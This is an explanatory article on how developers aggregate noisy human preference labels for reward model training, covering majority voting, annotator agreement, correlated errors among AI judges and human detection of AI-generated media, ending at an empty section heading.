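# Aggregating Noisy Human Preference Labels for Reward Model Training

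## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down a rule for, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge outputs, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then use that number to guide the training of the language model that the public uses.

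Annotators make mistakes, and on hard pairs many of their choices are little better than guesses. When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer has to turn their votes into one training label. This step is called aggregation, and the method affects which mistakes the reward model learns.

### From a choice to a score

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while response B vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere. The annotator picks A, and the dataset stores A as "chosen" and B as "rejected". Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

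*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Annotators then ranked four to nine model responses per prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs to train a reward model. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step. The reward in this last step comes from the reward model alone, so training pushes the language model towards any errors the reward model learned from its labels.

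A statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and their difference is the reward margin. Only the margin counts, since adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. A margin of zero means a 50% chance that an annotator picks A. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

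loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The margin is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator picked A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator picked B. The size of the loss's slope, which sets how strongly training pushes on the margin, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. So if the model is right that A is better, a mistaken label on this pair pushes on the margin almost three times as hard as a correct one.

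*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with a measure of how much more likely the model is to produce a response than a fixed reference model is (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Researchers have tested several aggregation methods with DPO, and the results are relevant to reward models because a wrong label enters both losses in the same place.

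### Where aggregation enters

Aggregation combines annotators' judgements of the same pair before the loss is computed. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so there is nothing to aggregate; *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) calls this typical of large-scale RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early data, in which a crowdworker chose between two responses at each turn of a conversation and marked how strong the preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone still reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". With one judgement per pair, mistakes can average out only inside the reward model, across similar pairs.

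A few public datasets hold several votes per pair. MultiPref has about 10,500 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements per pair. Two of the four come from crowdworkers and two from domain experts, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Each annotator picks a response or declares a tie, and says whether the winner is slightly or clearly better. (Kaufmann and colleagues count 227 annotators, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) count 189 in *Diverging Preferences*.) The standard way to reduce such votes to one label is to take the majority, but four votes may not produce a majority. The problem is worse in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, where each prompt has two to six annotators and the median is two.

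Nvidia publishes the HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert describes as the largest recent human preference sets released for models. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. They also compared the two responses to each prompt directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released those comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The comparison scale runs from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). It has no zero, so annotators cannot record a tie, though they can reject both responses as invalid.

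For each pair, the publishers then kept the three votes closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest votes were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they took a near-zero average to mean low confidence. That left 7,118 pairs.

The rule gives odd results in some cases. Votes of −1, −1 and +1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped, although response 1 would have won a majority vote. With five votes of +3, +3, +2, −3 and −3, the three closest are the positive ones, so the label is +3, "much better", even though two of the five people gave the opposite rating.

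*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same procedure to a much larger set of 40,476 samples, each labeled by three to five annotators. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. The samples cover general questions, science, code and 13 languages, and annotators for the specialist parts needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency. This release includes the pairs whose preference scores average to zero, but the team did not train reward models on them.

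### How often annotators agree

Early RLHF projects reported agreement as a plain percentage. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group that had not taken the screening test reached 77.3%. Bai and colleagues instead measured agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, which was about 63% on some 320 examples that the team suspected were a poor sample. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

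Recent figures for open-ended tasks are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Papers often convert such numbers into kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from guessing, so zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Guessing between two options gives 50% agreement, and 71.4% is about 43% of the way from there to 100%, so the paper's kappa is 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

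Agreement looks lower in MultiPref's raw votes, for which Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.268. They calculated 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when they derived preferences from the separate 1-to-5 scores. They used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so these values are not exactly comparable with the 0.428. Agreement was somewhat higher in HelpSteer2's direct comparisons, at 0.489.

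Much higher values exist, and selection explains at least some of them. Two annotators in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reached kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 when they compared records of AI agents at work. Written criteria for each type of task surely helped, but the annotators probably also saw few close calls, because AI judges had already scored the candidates and the dataset kept only pairs on which a second AI check confirmed the verdict. HelpSteer2 shows the effect of selection by itself, since nobody judged the pairs again. Keeping the three closest votes and dropping the widely spread pairs raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. The 0.890 that HelpSteer3-Preference reports also covers only the votes left after filtering.

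### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a pair has a correct answer, and each annotator chooses it with probability p, the annotator accuracy, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. It also corresponds to an accuracy of about 16%, because swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong.

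The agreement rate also hides how accuracy varies from item to item. If annotators are always right on 45% of the pairs and toss a coin on the other 55%, they will again agree about 73% of the time, but their average accuracy will be 73% instead of 84%, and every error will fall in the second group. Near-chance judgements are two-way choices with an accuracy close to 50%, like those in the second group. A dataset can have a respectable agreement rate even when more than half its judgements are near chance.

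A model can match an expert's votes more often than experts match each other, although agreement between experts is often taken as the limit. The paper on research reports, for example, treats its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. If we assume that experts are equally accurate and err independently, then by the same arithmetic, 71.4% agreement means that each expert is right about 83% of the time. A model that always gave the correct answer would therefore match a single expert's vote in about 83% of cases.

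### Where disagreement comes from

Some disagreement between labellers comes from slips, such as a skimmed paragraph or a misremembered instruction. Showing the same person the same pair twice can reveal these slips. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, repeated comparisons with ten people after three days. They favoured the same response again in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of 29 where the first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny, and some people may have changed their minds; Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling. Still, if people contradict themselves this often, that inconsistency alone explains a good part of the disagreement between them. Extra votes can help correct independent slips, provided that p is above one half.

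Collecting more labels does not correct mistakes that annotators share. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that these workers often preferred responses containing broken web links. A broken link makes a response look well sourced to anyone who does not click on it. If only some annotators click, the mistake appears as disagreement, but if nobody does, they all agree on the wrong answer, and more annotators with the same habits would only make that answer look more certain.

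Some disagreements reflect real differences in preference. If one person wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, neither vote is an error.

### The error profile

A comparison of aggregation methods should therefore consider each method's error profile, which is how many labels are wrong, on which items, in which direction and with what apparent confidence.

The effect of wrong labels on a reward model depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 100 random errors don't push the model towards any particular trait, but if all 100 favour a longer, worse response, the model learns to reward length. A filter like Nvidia's changes which errors remain as well as the error rate, since it removes the pairs on which annotators split and keeps those on which they were unanimously wrong.

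In HelpSteer2-Preference, response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons and response 1 won 36.5%, with an especially large gap among slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may prefer whichever response they read last. If annotators do prefer the last response, their errors on close pairs will all favour response 2.

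A count of errors can easily miss differences in how strongly annotators state their preferences. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the general, science and code labels cluster around "better" in either direction, while the multilingual labels cluster around zero, which means no preference. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, though easier prompts could also explain the pattern. Such habits affect training when the loss uses preference strength. Nvidia's team tried three Bradley-Terry losses on the HelpSteer2 comparisons, and the best-performing one multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to that strength. At the same margin, a mistaken "much better" therefore adds three times as much to the loss as a mistaken "slightly better".

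## What majority voting does to near-chance judgements

Majority voting is the simplest way to turn several votes into one label. The argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter picks the correct answer with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that voters err independently. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right.

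These conditions may all fail on hard comparisons. If p is only slightly above one half, the theorem holds, but extra votes improve the label very slowly. If p is below one half, extra votes make the label worse. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, nine votes may carry little more information than two or three.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Take an odd number n of annotators. The majority is right when more than half of them are right, so its accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all those outcomes:

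P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n annotators are right. With three annotators at p = 0.60, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority label is correct 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

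| Annotator accuracy (p) | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.45 | 45.0% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 37.9% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.55 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.60 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% |

Five votes cut the error rate from 25% to about 10% when p = 0.75, but only from 45% to 41% when p = 0.55. When p is below one half, majority voting increases the error rate. For example, nine people who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct label only 27% of the time.

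Adding two annotators to an odd-sized panel changes the majority label only if the original panel was split by one vote and both new annotators side with the minority. When that happens, the new label is correct with probability p, so the larger panel is more accurate on average only if p is above one half. At p = 0.55, going from one vote to three changes 13.6% of labels from wrong to right and 11.1% from right to wrong. The developer pays for three times as many judgements, and accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points.

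Near chance, the majority's accuracy rises above 50% roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so doubling that margin takes four times as many votes. If each vote is correct with probability p, reaching 90% accuracy takes about 40 votes per item at p = 0.60, about 160 at p = 0.55 and about 1,000 at p = 0.52. MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets have no more than five votes per item.

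This pattern also holds when annotators differ in accuracy. In *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models*, Li, Yu and Zhou (2013) proved that if all n annotators judge every item and their average accuracy w is above one half, the expected share of wrong majority labels is at most exp(−2n(w − 0.5)²). The bound is loose. At w = 0.60, it requires 115 votes to guarantee 90% accuracy, while direct calculation gives about 40. When w is below one half, the same expression is an upper bound on the expected share of correct labels, so that share shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate.

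Adding one more vote to an odd number of votes does not improve accuracy if annotators are equally accurate and a coin toss settles ties. For example, a majority of four is exactly as accurate as a majority of three. The fourth vote can affect the outcome only by turning a 2–1 result into a tie, and that tie is equally likely to come from a correct majority or an incorrect one. At p = 0.55, four annotators split evenly on 37% of items.

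### How much a lopsided vote proves

It is reasonable for a developer to trust a 5–0 label more than a 3–2 label, but how much more depends on p, which the developer cannot tell from the vote on a single item. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and each annotator is independently right with probability p. A lead of d votes then gives odds of (p/(1 − p))^d that the majority is right. At p = 0.75, a 5–0 vote is wrong less than once in 200 cases, but at p = 0.55 it is wrong 27% of the time. At p = 0.40, which is below chance, it is wrong 88% of the time.

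Only the size of the lead matters here, so an 8–6 vote is no stronger evidence than a 2–0 vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. The same calculation applies to human annotators.

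A split vote does not prove that an item was hard, either. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 advisers at p = 0.9, at least two will be on each side 61% of the time, although the majority is almost never wrong. With five votes, a 3–2 result occurs on 61% of items at p = 0.55 and still on 35% at p = 0.75. A filter that discards every close vote will therefore discard many easy items along with the hard ones.

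### When some items are below chance

Real datasets mix easy and hard items. Suppose annotators label 70% of the items with 75% accuracy and the other 30% with 40% accuracy, perhaps because the worse response in the hard pairs is more polished. With one vote per item, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 40% = 64.5%. The next table shows how accuracy changes with more votes.

| Votes per item | Overall accuracy | Error on easy items | Error on hard items | Hard items' share of all errors |
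|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 25% | 60% | 51% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 10% | 68% | 74% |
| 15 | 75.2% | 2% | 79% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Going from one vote to five raises overall accuracy by almost eight points, but the gain comes entirely from the easy items. Labels on the hard items become less accurate, and errors that were evenly divided between the two groups now fall mostly on the hard one. If a polished style misleads people on those items, the five-vote dataset contains more errors that reward polish, even though it has fewer errors overall.

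Overall accuracy peaks at 15 votes and then falls toward 70%, the share of items on which p is above one half. By 15 votes, voting has corrected nearly all the easy items, and additional votes mainly turn the remaining correct labels on hard items into wrong ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the general rule that, with unlimited votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which voters beat chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance.

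The same article describes a condition under which more votes never reduce overall accuracy, even when some items are below chance. Items at any given distance above one half must be at least as common as items the same distance below it. For example, items with an accuracy of 0.60 must be at least as common as items with an accuracy of 0.40. The mixed dataset's accuracy can fall because it has no items at 0.60 to offset those at 0.40. A high average accuracy does not rule out such a fall, so a developer would need to know how p varies across items.

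Keeping only unanimous items helps less than average annotator accuracy would suggest. If the developer of the mixed dataset collects five votes per item and keeps the items on which all five agree, 19% of the dataset remains and the error rate drops from 27.7% to 12.4%. Hard items account for 97% of the remaining errors. If annotators had the same average accuracy, 64.5%, on every item, only 4.8% of the unanimous labels would be wrong.

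Researchers have measured this effect in AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. Their error rates and shared blind spots are weak evidence about those of human annotators, but researchers can put the same question to them many times at low cost. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI judges check whether coding agents' work met specific written requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They ran each judge nine times per requirement and took majority votes.

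One judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong in most of its nine runs on 19.8% of the requirements. On these, its accuracy was 10.5% with one vote, 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine. The 0% is true by construction, because the team used the same nine runs to select these requirements. The binomial formula predicts the decline before that. The judge's overall score, which gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, rose by 0.6 points with three votes and then fell to 3.6 points below its single-vote level with nine.

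The other five judges in the test scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher on the coding tasks with majority voting than with a single vote. Majority voting therefore helped most judges, but not GPT-OSS-120B, which got too many items consistently wrong. An earlier study, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), similarly found that additional votes improved a model's answers to easy physics questions and worsened its answers to difficult ones. Its overall accuracy could therefore rise and then fall as the number of votes grew.

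### Errors that point one way

In the examples so far, annotators are equally likely to miss either answer. In practice, people often recognise one kind of item more easily than the other. Suppose annotators look at single items, half AI-generated and half real, and flag the ones they believe to be AI-generated. The AI content is subtle, so each annotator flags it only 45% of the time. Each also flags real content 20% of the time.

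With a majority of five, false alarms on real content fall from 20% to 5.8%, because p is 0.80 there. Misses on AI content rise from 55% to 59.3%, because p is 0.45. Overall accuracy improves from 62.5% to 67.4%, but misses now make up 91% of all errors, up from 73%. The majority labels only 23% of the items "AI-generated", although 50% are. With unlimited votes, it would label every item real.

Majority voting discards some of the information in the votes. It labels an item with two flags out of five as real, but AI content gets exactly two flags 1.6 times as often as real content does, so two flags are evidence that the item is AI-generated. If two flags are enough for an "AI-generated" label, misses fall to 25.6%, false alarms rise to 26.3%, and overall accuracy reaches 74%.

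The lower threshold produces more than four times as many false alarms as the majority rule, so whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The developer also needs a set of items of known origin to estimate how often annotators flag each kind of content.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this kind of adjustment with 28 language models in place of people. The models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions, all with known correct verdicts. They measured each model's error rates on half of the items, chose how many approvals to require, and tested the rule on the other half. Their loss measure counts both kinds of mistake, with the weight on a wrong approval ranging from a quarter to four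 times that on a wrong rejection.

Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Thresholds chosen from the measured error rates reduced it to 52.50, and also accounting for shared errors reduced it to 50.77, so most of the benefit came from dropping the fixed 50% cut-off. However, developers of preference datasets rarely have correct answers for half their items, and a threshold chosen from a small or unrepresentative sample could do worse than majority voting.

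### The effective number of votes

The arithmetic above assumes that annotators judging the same item err independently. Keeping them apart does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even when voters never influence one another, their votes can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or distracting surroundings. Two annotators labelling the same pair read the same misleading response under the same guidelines, and often under the same time pressure.

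A simple formula estimates how much information this overlap costs. Record each vote as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that a single vote has variance v = p(1 − p). The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Now suppose that any two votes have correlation r. The variance of their sum then includes n terms of v and n(n − 1) terms of rv, which gives the average a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to v/m, the variance of an average of m independent votes, and solving for m gives

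effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine votes with a correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent votes. Five such votes are equivalent to 2.3, so the last four add less than 0.4 of an independent vote. The effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/r, or about 3.3 here, however many annotators the developer hires.

Differences in item difficulty are enough to make annotators' errors correlated. In the mixed dataset of easy and hard items, annotators judge each item independently, but if one errs, the item is more likely to be hard, so the next annotator is more likely to err too. Across the dataset, r is 0.11, and five votes are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones.

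The formula works well for five votes in that dataset, but fails for a large number. It treats unlimited votes as equivalent to 1/0.11, or about nine, independent votes. Nine independent votes with an accuracy of 64.5% would give a correct majority 82% of the time, but the true limit is 70%. The effective number describes how much the average vote varies by chance, and doesn't account for items on which the majority would remain wrong however many votes were collected.

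*More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, makes the related point that correlations between pairs of voters set only a minimum for majority accuracy. The actual accuracy can be much higher because it also depends on how larger groups of votes coincide. So the effective number is useful for detecting redundant votes, but it is a poor predictor of how many labels will be right.

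### What panels of AI judges show

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this redundancy in nine language models from seven developers. On 1,000 items, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On 1,000 pairs of responses like those used in reward model training, the nine votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

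The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges who had the same error rates but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

The judges' shared errors also favoured one answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on about half of these the panel answered "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the full set. A reward model trained on such labels could learn the judges' common bias from the items on which they seem most certain.

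Item difficulty explains some of this correlation, but how much is hard to establish. Kohli let the simulated error rates depend on how strongly the human annotators had disagreed about each item, and this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones that mislead language models. The simulation would treat an item as easy if every human found it easy, even if it misled every model.

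Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the most accurate models tended to fail on the same items.

Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, some model had usually chosen the correct answer.

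Some evidence suggests that models' mistakes are more varied. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three leading models, found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks, and concluded that each model fails in its own way. These percentages look small partly because the models make few mistakes. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all items that either judge got wrong, two independent judges with 10% error rates would overlap by about 5%. At that error rate, the reported overlaps imply correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.27, and nine judges would be worth about three independent votes.

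For near-chance judgements, correlation of this size removes most of what little voting had to offer. Li and Hai derived a floor under the majority's error rate for judges who share part of their reasoning. In their model each judge forms a hidden score for an item, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two judges. With unlimited votes the error rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their measurements for open-weight models from different developers averaged about 0.6. With that value, unlimited votes would cut the error rate from 20% to 14% at p = 0.80, and from 45% to 44% at p = 0.55. Under independence, both would fall to zero.

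Human annotators' errors may well overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That estimate is probably too high, because the majority vote of the same annotators defined the correct answer. Any error that most of them shared counted as correct and could not be detected. Tests in which people judge content of known origin avoid this problem, because the correct answer does not depend on a vote.

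## Hard items: judging subtle AI-generated content

Researchers can rarely check preference labels against known correct answers. But when they ask a crowd to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, they know which are which, so they can count how often the crowd errs, on which items, and in which direction.

Recognising AI content and judging its quality are different tasks. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 detection studies, Ramos (2026) notes that evaluators often mistook AI-written application statements and manuscripts for human work and also thought them better written. Someone who prefers the AI-written statement may be wrong about who wrote it and still give a correct preference label. The detection evidence is therefore a poor guide to labels for tone or usefulness. It applies best to labels for realism, visible flaws and factual errors, where the annotator has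 to notice whether something is present.

### Three ways to score close to 50%

Detection studies often report an average accuracy near 50%. Everyone may have been guessing, but at least two other situations produce a similar average, and voting has a different effect in each. The table assumes nine independent votes per item.

| Situation | Average accuracy of one vote | Accuracy of the majority | How often two annotators agree |
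|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses on every item | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One expert, right 95% of the time, sits among eight guessers | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| Half the items have p = 0.75, half have p = 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

If everyone guesses, voting achieves nothing, but the wrong labels at least favour no particular trait.

When one expert labels alongside guessers, the majority vote is right 62% of the time, although the expert alone would be right 95% of the time. Agreement rates can't be used to identify the expert, because a guesser agrees with the expert and with other guessers equally often, half the time. Identifying the expert requires a second expert or some items with known answers.

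When half the items are easy and annotators judge the other half worse than chance, majority voting leaves overall accuracy at 50% but concentrates the errors on the harder items. The majority is right on 95% of the easy items and wrong on 95% of the others. Votes split 7–2 or wider on 60% of items, compared with 18% when everyone guesses, but half of those lopsided labels are wrong.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) contains a small example with three paintings. Participants split evenly on the one by a human artist, while 67.4% recognised the first AI painting and only 21.7% recognised the second. Average accuracy across the three paintings was 46.4%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a majority vote of nine independent participants with these percentages would be right 87% of the time on the first AI painting and 3% of the time on the second.

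A larger test had the same pattern. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people real portraits and Midjourney portraits of similar scenes, hand-picked for realism. Average accuracy was 54%, but accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image received only about 39 judgements, so some of this spread is due to chance, but if all 120 images had been equally hard, accuracy would rarely have fallen outside about 33% to 75%. People probably differed in skill too, since scores on the 20-image sessions had a standard deviation of 14 points, and equally skilled people would have produced about 11. Although some images fooled most people, the title overstates the result because others fooled few.

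Annotators can do worse than chance on an item when many of them rely on the same misleading cue. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites research in which people judged faces from an older type of image generator to be more realistic than real faces. One proposed explanation is that synthetic faces look more average and familiar.

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested how well 36 "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, could tell AI-generated faces from real ones. The super-recognizers scored 7% higher than a motivated control group and 15% higher than a typical sample. The control group often assumed that older-looking faces were real, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*. In a simulation, pooling the answers of eight super-recognizers raised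 accuracy significantly, but pooling the control group's answers did not improve it. The control group's members may have been guessing, or they may have relied on a shared cue that helps on some faces and misleads on others.

### Accuracy by medium

The 30 studies in Ramos, all published in 2025 or 2026, give 34 estimates of how often people can tell AI content from human content. Eight estimates were significantly above chance (50%) and one was significantly below. The eight include all three estimates for voice, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text.

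These counts probably understate people's ability to recognise AI-generated content. Ramos calculated the confidence intervals from the number of raters rather than the number of judgements. This is cautious, because one person's answers are not independent, but it means a study with 20 raters needs about 72% accuracy to count as above chance. Several text studies had fewer than ten raters. In one, two raters recognised AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the result did not count as above chance. The text result therefore reflects small samples as well as hard texts.

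Some text studies found accuracy close to or below chance. Twenty language instructors had a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation. In another study, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those without that warning. The wording of annotators' instructions may therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the item.

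Results for images and video range from near chance to well above it. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) collected about 750,000 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,667 adults who judged portraits. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports separate results for everyday scenes and "special" scenarios. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 reviewers to judge video clips of events such as wars and disasters.

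| Study | Content | Correct on AI items | Correct on real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging the Gap* | Images, special scenarios | 40% | 79% |
| Pavão | Hand-picked portraits | 52% | 56% |
| *Bridging the Gap* | Images, everyday scenes | 58% | 80% |
| Liang and colleagues | Video of crisis events | 60% | 72% |
| Kamali and colleagues | Images of people | 76% | 74% |
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 85% | 86% |

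The figures from Kamali and colleagues leave out 72 images that more than 90% of participants judged correctly, so accuracy on the full set was higher. Among participants who saw at least ten images, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right. Only 1% would do so by guessing, but 24% would if everyone were 75% accurate, so this result is only modest evidence for a group of experts. In the data from Kim and colleagues, accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for people in their sixties, so two annotators from the same "human" pool can have very different values of p.

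In the studies with large gaps between the last two columns, people mostly erred by mistaking AI content for real content. Voting can widen this gap, as in the earlier example of subtle AI content. Five independent votes on equally hard images would change the 79% and 40% in the special scenarios to 94% and 31%.

Giving people examples worked better. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, accuracy on AI images rose from 42% to 56% after participants saw a few examples, and accuracy on real images also rose slightly. The 14-point gain matters more than its size suggests, because extra votes start to help once accuracy passes 50%.

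In the video study, shared errors made unanimous wrong labels more common. Reviewers called generated clips real 33.9% of the time. If every clip had been equally convincing and reviewers had erred independently, all three reviewers of a clip would have called it real in about 625 of 16,038 cases, but they did so in 1,080. Allowing for some generators being more convincing than others raises the expected number to about 800. Differences between clips from the same generator, or between reviewers, would have to explain the rest.

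Liang and colleagues then gave the 1,080 clips to two more reviewers, who both called the same 633 real. Each of those clips now had five mistaken votes out of five. If reviewers made mistakes independently, only about 70 clips would be expected to. Half of the 633 came from two generators, Kling and Seedance 2.0. A developer who kept only unanimous labels would keep all 633 errors, and a reward model trained on them to spot generated video could learn that these two generators' typical output looks real.

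Replacing people with AI judges can change which kind of error is more common, as well as the number of errors. Kim and colleagues gave the portraits to 19 models. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8% in July 2026, above the average for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. The human participants made the two kinds of mistake about equally often.

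### A Reddit community and a panel of experts

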